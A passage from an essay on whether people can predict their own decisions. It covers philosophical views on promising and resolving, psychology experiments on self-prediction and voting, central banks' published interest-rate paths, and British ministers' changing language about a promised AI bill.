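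A low chance of success also doesn't remove the reasons for trying. White imagines a criminal, Green, standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably walk out again without confessing. Confessing may still be so important that he should go in anyway.

But White doesn't think that a person may use predictions of her own failings however she likes. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular with the people he is with. Expected utility seems to support him. Suppose the betrayal has a value of −10 whenever it happens, the popularity is worth 3, and Pierre thinks it 95% likely that he will tell later if he doesn't tell now:

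Tell now: −10 + 3 = −7

Keep quiet for now: 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5

White thinks Pierre is plainly wrong to tell the secret, and not only because his motive is selfish. Telling it to cheer up someone else would be no better, because if Pierre were a loyal friend, his reasons for keeping the secret would outweigh whatever he could gain by telling it. He is treating his disloyalty as an opportunity to collect a benefit he would otherwise have to give up.

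White's rule compares three courses of action. The best is to keep the secret for good, the second best is to tell it now, and the worst is to tell it later for no benefit. Pierre may tell now because he expects that he would otherwise tell later, but only for reasons that don't also favour telling now over never telling. Popularity does favour telling now over never telling, so the 3 it adds doesn't count. Without the 3, telling now is worth −10 and keeping quiet is worth −9.5, so he should keep quiet.

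The rule gives a different answer if Pierre speaks early to limit the harm. Suppose he expects that if he waits, he will blurt the secret out when it would do his friend three times as much damage:

Tell now: −10

Keep quiet for now: 0.95 × (−30) = −28.5

Protecting his friend's reputation is not a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it for good. The rule therefore lets him count it, and he may tell now. In the Mother's Day example, you would send an email to avoid hurting your mother, which is also a reason to call and be kind.

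Hieronymi agrees about both versions of Pierre but gives a slightly different account of how they differ. She thinks the first Pierre goes wrong less in his attitude to his own weakness than in the reasons he acts on. He tries to avoid a bad decision later by acting now on the same reasons that would make the later decision bad. She thinks people who plan around a failing should still act only on the reasons they would want to act on if they could rely on themselves.

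White's rule allows some choices that look wrong. In his example, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. The rule allows this because saving money doesn't conflict with quitting for good, but keeping the packet makes her more likely to fail. White is unsure whether this calls for a further rule. Perhaps an ordinary calculation is enough, since quitting is so valuable that even a slightly better chance of it could be worth more than $10.

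### Certain of a decision you haven't made

Procrastinate and Pierre both predict that they will do something they shouldn't. In her April 2026 draft, Hieronymi argues that this causes the difficulty in their cases, and that prediction and decision are otherwise compatible. Suppose Ruth knows what she cares about and what she finds convincing, and is certain that she will take the new job. She still has to decide to take it, because being certain that she will accept isn't accepting, and her certainty gives her no reason to put off deciding.

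Hieronymi thinks people confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness, whatever she does. She is uncertain whether she will fall ill, but she has no decision to make about it. Ruth is certain that she will accept, partly because she is certain what she will decide, but her acceptance still depends on that decision. According to Hieronymi, Ruth needs to believe that the outcome depends on her decision in order to deliberate, but she doesn't need to believe that the decision could go either way.

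This is an objection to the weak thesis, which most critics of Levi had not challenged. If it succeeds, the strong thesis fails too, because someone who is certain that she will take an option has an act-credence of 1.

A defender could say that Ruth is certain only because she has already decided while going over her reasons. Hieronymi admits that this is hard to rule out when a forecast comes from the same facts as the decision, so she gives an example in which the forecast comes from someone else. A woman believes she will adopt a child because her best friend, whom she trusts, is confident that she will. But the decision is complicated, and the woman doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she works through them and comes closer to adopting, she doesn't need to suspend her belief in the forecast. If anything, she becomes more impressed by how well her friend knows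 her.

The defender's better reply is that trusting a friend isn't the same as being absolutely certain. If the woman is 99% confident, she can still deliberate according to the weak thesis, so the example counts only against the strong thesis. To get complete certainty, Hieronymi has to use stranger cases. In one, a woman pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make her decide, every morning at 7:30, to go for a walk. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, still sure that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and goes. But until 7:30 she is predicting a later decision, which even defenders of the strong thesis usually allow. And if she is certain at 7:30 that she will walk, Levi would say that staying on the couch is no longer a serious possibility for her, and so not an option.

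Hieronymi could answer that the woman would stay on the couch if she decided to, which is all most people mean by saying it's up to her. Levi can keep the weak thesis by insisting on his narrower use of "option", but the thesis is then less relevant to whether certainty would stop anyone from making up her mind. The five-and-ten program gives the weak thesis better support, because the program became certain before it had compared its options properly, and so chose badly. The woman who trusts her friend isn't in that position, as long as she still weighs the reasons for herself.

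In the unhappy cases, a person's evidence suggests she will do one thing while her reasons favor another. Hieronymi would like her to change the prediction if she can. For example, someone who knows that he will give in and comfort a crying child, though he thinks it best to let the child cry, can leave the house and let his partner take over. If no such plan is available, a person may have to settle for the next best option, as Procrastinate does when he declines the review. Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible for him to agree to it and just resolve harder.

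She also disagrees with Marušić about what the professor's record shows. She thinks it is evidence that he is unreliable as well as that writing the review is difficult. Writing it might be the least difficult way to get a good result, if he could rely on himself to do it. She admits that she may still need to answer Marušić's puzzle, since people who resolve to do something unlikely have to take some view of whether they will do it.

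### Promising what you will probably not do

If the runner breaks his resolution, he mostly lets himself down, but someone who breaks a promise also lets down the person who relied on it. Marušić's example is someone who considers promising to wait for a partner who is going to war, knowing that people often break such promises. If she thinks she may well not wait, her promise seems insincere, and if she is sure she will wait, she seems irrational. She may mislead her partner in either case.

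She could promise only to try. D'Cruz and Kalef argue in *Promising to Try* (2015) that responsible people typically do this when they see a significant chance of failing. Marušić calls the idea a "non-starter" for promises such as fidelity. It makes sense to promise to try to be somewhere at two o'clock, because the train may be late. But only a person's own choices can stop her from being faithful, so a promise to try suggests that she might not keep trying. He also objects that it's unclear what she would be committing to. Still, by promising only to try, she warns the other person of a risk that she would conceal by promising outright.

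In *The Promising Puzzle* (2021), Anna Brinkerhoff starts from the idea that people should make a promise only if they rationally believe they will keep it. She thinks that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that this rules out fewer promises than it seems to, because our evidence often supports the belief that we will follow through. This is plausible for many promises. A person usually knows more about herself than general statistics show, and having promised gives her a new reason to act. But these points don't help someone with a poor record of keeping her promises.

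Marušić objects to any rule that people may promise only what they have enough evidence to predict. He thinks such a rule would make the strength of a reason for acting depend on how well it predicts the act, though people can have excellent reasons to do what they find very hard. White's reply about planning also applies here. Someone can recognise an excellent reason to do something, and even attempt it, without being in a position to assure anyone that she will do it.

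Marušić says that the recipient of a promise should normally treat it as an occasion for trust rather than as evidence of what the promiser will do. If the recipient trusts the promiser, he takes her word for it. He needn't trust everyone, because some people aren't trustworthy, but Vavova asks how he can tell who is. If an unfaithful lover promises to be faithful, the obvious things to consider are the lover's honesty, character and record, which anyone would also consider in predicting what the lover will do.

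The importance of prediction to the hearer is clear if Ruth's promise to visit on Friday leads the manager to clear the team's afternoon. Suppose clearing it costs him 100, and a visit is worth 200. If Ruth keeps nine out of ten promises of this kind, he can expect to gain from relying on her, but if she keeps three out of ten, he can expect to lose:

Reliable: 0.9 × 200 − 100 = 80

Unreliable: 0.3 × 200 − 100 = −40

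Ruth's reasons for coming may be excellent in both cases, but he can't make this decision from her reasons alone. Only she can decide whether to come. So if she knows she usually fails to turn up, and he doesn't know this, it seems she owes him both the visit and a warning before he relies on her. The accuracy of her warning would depend on how well people can predict their own behavior, which psychologists have tested.

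She could also make the visit more likely, for example by asking Daniel to drive her there, and then promise with a clear conscience. If she can do neither, she probably shouldn't promise, which is also Hieronymi's view of Pierre and his friend's secret. But a warning needn't cancel a promise. Ruth can say, "I promise to come, but I've missed most of my appointments this year, so don't clear the afternoon until I've set off." She has committed herself to coming and given the manager the evidence he needs to predict whether she will. If she stays at home, the warning may have kept him from clearing the afternoon for nothing, but she has still broken her promise.

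## From 1980: experiments on people predicting their own behaviour

Ruth's warning to the manager is useful only if she can predict herself reasonably well. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, and whether making a prediction changes what they do.

The psychologist Steven Sherman raised both questions in 1980 with three small experiments. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) review them in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*. In the best-known experiment, Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 48% said they would. When this group later received the real request, 31% agreed. Among people who received the request without predicting first, only 4% agreed.

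| Request | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect money for charity | 48% | 31% | 4% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 29% | 33% | 67% |

Sherman called these errors "self-erasing". The predicted 48% was far above what people do when nobody asks them to predict, but making the prediction moved their behaviour towards it. In the other two experiments, people predicted they would resist an odd request more often than people normally do, and they then did. The numbers were small. The charity experiment had 91 people in two groups of about equal size, so the 4% was about two people and the 31% about fourteen.

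### Predicting oneself and predicting other people

People usually think they are kinder than average, which could mean that they overrate themselves or that they underrate everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found that it was mostly the former. Their participants predicted other people's generous acts much more accurately than their own. Dunning gives some of the figures in *The paradox of knowing* (2013), and the amounts of money come from Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001):

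| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoners' dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving away part of a $5 fee | about $2.50 | about $1.80 | $1.53 |

Counting yes answers can make people look more overconfident than they are. Suppose each of 100 students thinks she is 60% likely to buy a daffodil, and each is right. If they have to answer yes or no, all 100 may say yes, because that is the more likely outcome, but only about 60 will buy one. Their forecasts then seem 40 points too high, even though their credences were accurate. This can't explain the results for the $5 fee, where people named an amount.

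It also can't explain a later experiment that Dunning describes, in which students gave probabilities. They imagined a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces, and thought they were about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the spill, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The predictions about others were also too high, but the predicted drop was about the right size. The students knew that people help less in a group, but didn't apply this to themselves.

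In one of the voting studies that Dunning describes, people predicted whether they would vote only slightly better than other students did. The correlation between people's predictions and what they did was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the other students, who knew just five facts about each person's view of the election, it was 0.48. People who overrate themselves can still get a high correlation, because it measures how well predictions distinguish those who will act from those who won't. Hájek had argued that people have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. This result doesn't quite refute him, because the five facts included the voter's own reports of how interested she was and how pleased she would be if her candidate won. But it suggests that people gain little from whatever further evidence they have.

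### Stated voting plans and voting records

Elections are a good test because American states keep public records of who voted. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews from three elections to these records. In the 2008 presidential election, 13% of those who had said they were almost certain to vote didn't. In a 2011 recall election in Wisconsin, the figure for those who had said they definitely would vote was 17%. In New Jersey in 2009 it was 54%, but that survey covered only black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 and not in 2006, so their voting habits were unusually hard to infer.

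People who said they wouldn't vote were often wrong too. More than half of them voted in 2008, as did 29% in New Jersey and 40% in Wisconsin. Their past behaviour was a better guide. The table compares people who had voted in neither of two earlier elections but said they would vote this time with people who had voted in both but said they wouldn't:

| Share who voted | Voted in neither before, said yes | Voted in both before, said no |
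|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential election | 65% | 76% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 40% | 66% |
| Wisconsin, 2011 | 56% | 82% |

In all three elections, the regular voters who said they would stay at home were more likely to vote than the non-voters who said they would turn out. Each group in the last column had only 70 to 122 people, but the pattern is consistent. Self-predictions were still of some use. In New Jersey, among people who had voted in neither earlier election, 40% of those who said they would vote did so, against 24% of those who said they wouldn't. Forecasts that combined people's answers with their voting records were somewhat better than forecasts from the records alone.

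Forgetting their past behaviour does not seem to explain why people mispredict what they will do. In Wisconsin, interviewers asked half the respondents whether they had voted in an election that April before asking about the coming one, and asked the other half in the reverse order. About 80% remembered correctly, but reminding people first made no difference to the accuracy of their predictions, which was 80% in both halves.

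### Whether making a prediction changes the act

All the respondents in these surveys made a prediction, so their records can't show whether predicting made them more likely to vote. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group that hadn't been asked to predict. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) telephoned 60 Ohio State University students on the evening before the 1984 presidential election. The callers checked that everyone knew where and when to vote, then drew slips to decide which students to ask, "Do you expect that you will vote or not?"

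All 32 students asked to predict whether they would vote said they would. The researchers couldn't check the claims of four students who said they had voted elsewhere. Among the rest, 87% of those who had made a prediction voted, compared with 62% of those who hadn't. The difference is large, but it isn't statistically significant under a stricter version of the test. The callers also asked everyone who said yes for their most important reason for voting, so giving a reason may have contributed to the difference. A similar experiment on registering to vote, a month earlier, found a difference of about ten points, which could easily have been due to chance.

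Greenwald and other colleagues then tried larger samples in Seattle. Among 1,139 voters studied during a close Senate race in 1986, turnout was 86% for those who predicted whether they would vote and 87% for those who didn't. Spangenberg and Greenwald point out that turnout was already so high that a question could hardly have raised it. In a quieter primary the next year, 44% of those who predicted voted, against 35% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only people with middling voting records showed a clear effect.

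Researchers also found effects outside elections. Lapsed members of a health club who predicted whether they would use it made about ten visits over the next six months, compared with five for other lapsed members. When students predicted whether they would cheat on a take-home quiz, 51% did not cheat, compared with 29% of those who made no prediction. But when a university asked its graduates to predict whether they would donate, 46% pledged money, the same proportion as among graduates it hadn't asked. The graduates seem to have taken the question as an attempt to manipulate them.

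Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to roughly 61%. But the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which could happen if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. A standard correction for 18 apparently missing studies lowered the average to 0.15. The effect was also weaker outside the laboratory, among people who weren't students, and when more time passed between the question and the act.

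In a later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) combined 43 trials with about 104,000 participants and found an even smaller effect of 0.06, equivalent to an increase of under 3 percentage points in a behaviour that half of people already do. They too found signs of publication bias. The effect was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

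The review by Miles and colleagues covers health questionnaires in general, including questions about attitudes and past behaviour, so it isn't a direct test of self-prediction. But registered trials are the best protection against selective reporting, and they give little reason to expect effects like Sherman's from a typical question. MacKay argued that a forecast can change the person who hears it. If predicting one's own behaviour usually changes it so little, a person can often ignore this effect when she makes a forecast.

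### What a yes can mean

Ruth's "I will be there on Friday" could be a forecast or an intention, and so could the students' answers to Greenwald's callers. A student who says she will vote may have considered how often she votes, or she may have decided to vote during the call. She may also just want to sound like a good citizen.

If she was deciding, she could have stayed at home without misjudging herself, and if she was being polite, we can't infer what she believed from her answer. The interpretation also affects what the experiments show about influence, because it would be surprising if a mere forecast made people vote, but not if a decision did.

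At least some people who say they will vote seem to be insincere. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports two studies of people who said they would vote, most of whom didn't. In the first, callers rated how likely each person was to vote. The people they rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those they rated as unlikely to. In the second, the callers' accuracy depended on signs of uncertainty and deception in people's manner. In the Seattle primary, 75% of the people with poor voting records said they would vote, but few did. Spangenberg and Greenwald suspect that many of them knew they probably wouldn't.

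People can also be insincere when they say they won't vote. Rogers and Aida suggest that some say this to get off the telephone or to show their disgust with politics. Others may have made an honest forecast before a campaign or their friends persuaded them to vote.

Researchers can try to separate forecasts from decisions by changing the question. The three elections that Rogers and Aida studied don't test whether this works, because interviewers asked about "chances" in one, what people "plan" in another and what they "intend" in the third. Across many experiments, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 for asking people to predict and 0.12 for asking about their intentions. If the effect came from people deciding on the spot, one might expect a question about intentions to work at least as well. But only 15 tests used intention questions alone, and the difference wasn't statistically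 significant.

Some laboratory studies, including many of Dunning's, have one group predict and a different group face the real choice. This stops the predictions from influencing the choices, but it doesn't show what people meant by their predictions.

Paying for accuracy would discourage polite answers, but it would run into the problem Spohn found with bets. Suppose a student thinks she is 60% likely to vote, and a researcher offers her $20 if her answer is right. She can guarantee herself the money by deciding now and then doing what she said. The payment therefore encourages her to replace her forecast with a decision and gives her a reason to stick to it. A smaller payment would interfere less but would also give her less reason to answer honestly. The researcher could avoid the problem by paying a friend who can't influence her to predict whether she'll vote, but that would measure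 the friend's credence.

### What the experiments mean for act-credences

The surveys count against the idea that people can't put odds on their own acts. When interviewers asked people for the "chances" that they would vote in 2008, fewer than 1% refused to answer, and several hundred chose "50-50". But they were predicting a later act, and Spohn and Levi came to allow credences about those. Greenwald's students were also predicting what they would do the next day, and Sherman's volunteers how they would respond to a request they hadn't yet received. So these experiments barely test the strong thesis, which covers only present options. Even if people gave odds while making a choice, that wouldn't show that they should have such credences.

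These experiments may offer some support for Liu and Price's view that someone who asks herself what she will do ordinarily considers her reasons for acting, not evidence about herself. Epley and Dunning found that people were unwilling to predict their own behaviour from how often people in general act that way, though they did this more readily when predicting others' behaviour. According to Dunning, people put too much weight on their own intentions and aspirations and too little on their circumstances. The Wisconsin voters' predictions got no better when they had just recalled their records, which is also consistent with Liu and Price's view.

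But if people usually predict their own behaviour this way, they often get it wrong, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they can't do it another way. Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or leaving the prediction to someone who knows you a little. For Ruth, that would mean taking Daniel's 70% seriously. Poor accuracy gives her a reason to correct her credence rather than go without one.

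## 1997 to 2026: governments that forecast their own decisions

Most participants in the self-prediction experiments answered yes or no. Some central banks make more demanding predictions by publishing the interest rates they expect to set over the next two or three years, which anyone can later compare with the rates they actually set.

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, its policy rate, at meetings held several times a year. Households and firms often borrow for much longer than that, so they care about where the rate will be in two years' time, and the bank has a reason to tell them. *Forward Guidance* gives the dates at which the main banks began to do so:

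| Central bank | Since | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 1997 | A path for the 90-day interest rate |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 2005 | A path for its policy rate |
| Sveriges Riksbank (Sweden) | 2007 | A path for its policy rate |
| Federal Reserve (United States) | 2012 | Each policymaker's figure for the policy rate at the end of each year |

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand influences the 90-day rate, but the market sets it. In 2016 the Bank switched from projecting this rate to projecting its own policy rate, a change that the blog post *The Reserve Bank interest rate projections* (2016) calls "a pretty minor matter". The change also matters little for the strong thesis, because the market rate depends on the policy rate. A probability for the market rate therefore already implies something about the policy rate, just as Ruth's credence about her flat implied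 one about the job.

The Norwegian and Swedish banks also drew bands around their early paths to show how likely the rate was to stay within each band, so each bank was publishing probabilities for its own decisions.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

A published path could be a forecast or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguished Delphic from Odyssean guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, only forecasts. Odyssean guidance binds the bank, and is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

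In slides for the paper, Campbell and colleagues split the policy rate into two parts:

policy rate = g(economic conditions) + deviation from the rule

Here g is the bank's usual way of responding to the economy. Suppose g gives a rate of 0.5% when unemployment is 8%, and 2% when unemployment is 6.5%. If the bank expects 8% unemployment in two years and announces a rate of 0.5%, its guidance is Delphic. If unemployment falls faster than expected, the bank will raise the rate sooner without breaking its word. If the bank instead announces that it will hold the rate at 0.5% even with unemployment at 6.5%, it has promised to deviate from g by −1.5 points, and the guidance is Odyssean.

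A bank might want to make such a promise when its rate is near zero and it can't cut further, because the prospect of cheap borrowing later encourages people to borrow and spend now. But the promise is hard to keep. A draft of *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012) explains that the rule describes what the bank prefers to do, so the bank will be tempted to return to it when the time comes. The bank is then like the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who gains from intending tonight to do something she will have no reason to do tomorrow.

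If people take "rates will stay low for two years" as a forecast, it suggests that the economy will be weak for that long, so they have a reason to spend less. But if they take it as a promise that borrowing will stay cheap even after a recovery, they have a reason to spend more.

In August 2011 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stated that it "currently anticipates" that economic conditions were "likely to warrant" exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". Both verbs are predictive, so the sentence is grammatically Delphic. The committee later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with a threshold. It anticipated that the low rate would be appropriate at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that the committee projected inflation of no more than 2.5% and long-term inflation expectations stayed steady.

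With the threshold, people knew which facts to watch, which made the statement more like a commitment, though its verb was still "anticipates". The threshold was also one-sided, because the committee hadn't said it would raise the rate once unemployment fell below 6.5%. Unemployment fell below that level in the spring of 2014, shortly after the committee had dropped the threshold. The committee first raised the rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%, so it had done everything it said it anticipated doing.

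It is harder to say whether the Fed had also kept a promise. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimate that the Fed would have done better by following its rule in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, after the date-based wording began, its Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target. If so, wording that looked like a forecast came with some of the effects of a commitment. But inflation was below target for most of the period, which gave the Fed an ordinary reason to keep rates low. The committee may never have been much tempted to break its word, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would have resisted.

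### How far the paths missed

The published paths have not been very accurate. *Interest Rate Forecasts* found that the New Zealand bank's projections of its own policy were excellent for the coming quarter, reasonable for the one after and useless beyond that. In February 2022 the Riksbank expected to raise its rate from zero in the second half of 2024, but it did so in April 2022.

The Fed's figures are easy to check. The table compares the median figure that its policymakers gave each December for the end of the following year with the middle of the range they had actually set by then:

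| Published in December | Median for a year later | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 2016 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2017 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 2018 | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 2019 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The average miss is just under one percentage point, and three of the eight years account for most of it. In at least two of those three, the policymakers seem to have misjudged the world more than themselves. In December 2019, nobody at the Fed foresaw the pandemic. In December 2021, the median forecast for inflation over the next year was 2.6%, but actual inflation was nearly 6%. In the formula, they put the wrong economic conditions into g. An onlooker who knew exactly how the Fed responds to inflation, but shared its inflation forecast, would have missed by about as much.

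This error differs from the one psychologists found in students, who overrated their own generosity. It fits Liu and Price's point about transparency fairly well. A committee that asks itself what it will do next year looks mainly at prices and jobs, and hardly at its own past votes, so its answer is only about as reliable as its view of the economy.

A bank could still learn from its record. *Central bank forecasts of policy interest rates* tests the Norwegian and Swedish paths for bias, efficiency and precision. A path is biased if it is too high or too low on average, and inefficient if the bank could have improved it with information it already had, such as its own earlier errors. These are tests for predictions. If a path were a commitment, the right test would be whether the bank had kept to it, and a bank that followed an outdated path would pass.

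Banks do seem to keep to their paths a little. *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts* asks whether the rates that New Zealand and Norway set depended on what the two banks had earlier said they would set. It adds the old forecasts to a standard rule for interest rates, and finds that they help explain the later decisions even after one allows for inflation and the other usual influences. The term for this is "forecast adherence". One explanation is that the banks value having been right, and so nudge the rate towards the forecast. As an illustration, if a bank gave its old forecast a weight of 0.2, and had forecast 3% when conditions now called for 2%, it would set

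0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2%

That would be a milder version of what Sherman's volunteers did when they predicted they would collect for charity and then agreed to. Another explanation is that the old forecast reflects information the bank had but the statistical rule omits, in which case the bank isn't adhering to its forecast. The result reported in the abstract doesn't rule this out.

### Whether a committee is one deliberator

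Different people usually make the bank's forecasts and its decisions, although "the bank" has so far been treated like one person who does both. Staff economists prepare a forecast, and a committee votes on the rate.

The staff are in Daniel's position. They have no vote, so the strong thesis lets them put any odds they like on the committee's decision. The committee members are in a more curious position. No single member can choose the rate, so her only options are her own votes. She might seem free, then, to assign a probability to a rise. But suppose a committee of nine decides by majority, and she is undecided. She thinks there is a 50% chance that at least five of the other eight will vote for a rise, and a 20% chance that they will split four to four and leave it to her:

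P(rise, if she votes for it) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

P(rise, if she votes against it) = 0.5

If her overall credence in a rise is 64%, Spohn's formula gives her an act-credence for her own vote:

(0.64 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.7

So under the strong thesis, she must not have any overall credence in a rise unless she is sure that her vote won't matter. The economist in the next office can have one and tell her what it is, but she must not adopt it until she has decided how to vote. This seems a strange demand, since her job includes knowing where interest rates are likely to go.

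The Fed avoids the difficulty by asking each of its policymakers what interest rate he or she would consider *appropriate* at the end of each year. There are up to 19 policymakers, and only 12 vote at any one meeting. Each answer gives a view of what the Fed should do, so even someone who expects to lose every vote can answer honestly. Newspapers and traders commonly use the median answer as a prediction of the Fed's decisions, though none of the policymakers was asked to predict them.

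At the Riksbank, by contrast, the board that decides the rate has also decided on the path, and members have formally dissented from both. A board can vote on a forecast, but formal dissent makes more sense if the path is partly a plan. Levi held that people can predict their later choices, but not the later steps of a plan they are now adopting. His thesis therefore allows the path if it is a forecast of later meetings, but not if the board is choosing the whole path today.

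Donald Kohn, a Fed official, worried about this ambiguity in 2005, in remarks that Wrightson ICAP's *New Zealand* reprints. He thought that even vague talk about future policy "could create presumptions about a string of policy actions", which made it hard for policymakers to agree on what to say. A member who accepts a forecast of three more rate rises may find, when the third comes up for a decision, that her colleagues think she has already agreed to it.

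Deliberation does not obviously crowd out prediction in a central bank. The staff forecast and the committee decides, like the separate parts of the mind that Rabinowicz suggested, but the committee reads the staff's forecast before voting. Even if the committee set the forecast aside while it discussed the merits of a rate rise, the bank would still have it and could use it, for example to plan its own finances. Only a bank with no forecasting staff, whose committee members all refused to guess, would lack a prediction of its own decision, as the strong thesis requires. The thesis could still be true of each member in the minutes before she votes.

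### Forecasts that leave the decision out

Many official forecasters are not allowed to predict what their own government will do, or prefer not to. Instead, they make conditional forecasts, in which they assume a policy and work out what follows from it.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the federal budget for Congress on the assumption that current law will generally stay the same. In January 2025, many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of the year, so the CBO's projection included the extra revenue. The party that controlled Congress had campaigned on extending the cuts, and in July Congress did so, in an act that the CBO estimated would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The CBO's projection was not intended to predict that decision. Its method spares a small non-partisan office from having to say whether politicians will keep their word, and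 gives every new bill the same starting point. But it doesn't show how likely that starting point is. A reader who takes the projection for a forecast will be misled whenever Congress sets an expiry date that few people expect it to respect.

The CBO also makes exceptions to its assumption that current law will stay the same. It has to assume that some large spending programmes will continue after their legal authority runs out, and that annual spending will generally rise with inflation.

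The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has a Stated Policies Scenario that covers policies governments have adopted and some they have only proposed. The agency insists that its scenarios are not forecasts, but its analysts have to judge which proposals have enough support to include. That judgement is very close to a prediction of what governments will do. Each policy is either included or left out, so the scenario doesn't show the analysts' doubts. If energy use later differs from the scenario, a reader can't easily tell whether a government dropped a policy or the IEA misjudged the price of solar panels.

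The Bank of England has usually based its forecasts on the interest rates that financial markets expect, not those its own committee expects. But if the Bank forecasts that inflation will fall far below its target at the market's rates, readers can infer that the committee doesn't expect to set rates that high. In November 2022, markets expected rates to peak at about 5.25%, and most of the committee said outright that the peak would probably be lower. Rates peaked at 5.25%, so the markets predicted the committee's decisions better than the committee did.

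### Britain's AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Statements about AI policy seldom include figures or assumptions, so readers have to interpret them by their verbs. Britain's governing Labour Party has made a long series of such statements about a single bill.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election pledged to ensure the safe development of AI "by introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A manifesto pledge is a commitment, at least politically, because the party asks for votes in return. Many observers expected a bill at once. As Euronews (2024) reported, the King's Speech that opened Parliament two weeks later said only that the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, rightly calls this "somewhat more tentative". A pledge to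 introduce regulation had become a promise to try. Marušić's complaint about promising to try to be faithful applies here, because a government with a large majority doesn't need luck to introduce a bill.

Later that month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said, "We will shortly launch a consultation". Sarah Olney, an opposition MP, pointed out in *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025) that more than a year later there had been no consultation or bill. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the delay to fear of a backlash from the new American administration, and quotes a senior Labour source who said there were still "no hard proposals".

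Ministers meanwhile kept describing their state of mind. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, Lord Vallance told the Lords in April 2025 that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". In July, Twycross (2025) wrote in a ministerial letter that the government was "clear in our ambition". "Remain committed" refers to an existing commitment but adds no date or other detail that would let a listener tell whether the government was keeping it. An ambition isn't even an intention, since people can have ambitions they don't plan to pursue.

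Asked in June 2025 when he would bring proposals forward, the minister Chris Bryant replied, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". This apparent conditional commitment depended on the government's own choice, since the government decided whether it had proposals. It resembles the runner's decision to run unless he feels like staying in bed.

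By November the language had changed again. Baroness Lloyd, another minister, told peers that the government "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. This is a stock phrase, but people speculate about things they can't settle, and the government was being asked about its own programme. Levi might have approved, since he holds that a body that is still deciding should not put odds on its choice. But ministers more likely had a fairly good idea of the odds and didn't want to publish them. Within weeks, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no bill.

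The King's Speech of May 2026 didn't mention one. In a Lords debate the next month, Lord Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" (Hansard, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked the minister why the government had changed its approach. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, so it is best to regulate most AI where people use it. These may be good reasons for the policy, but they were just as available in 2024, and she didn't say what had changed. Reasons for the new policy might have been enough if the manifesto had merely expressed an intention, but someone who breaks a commitment also owes the other side an explanation for breaking it.

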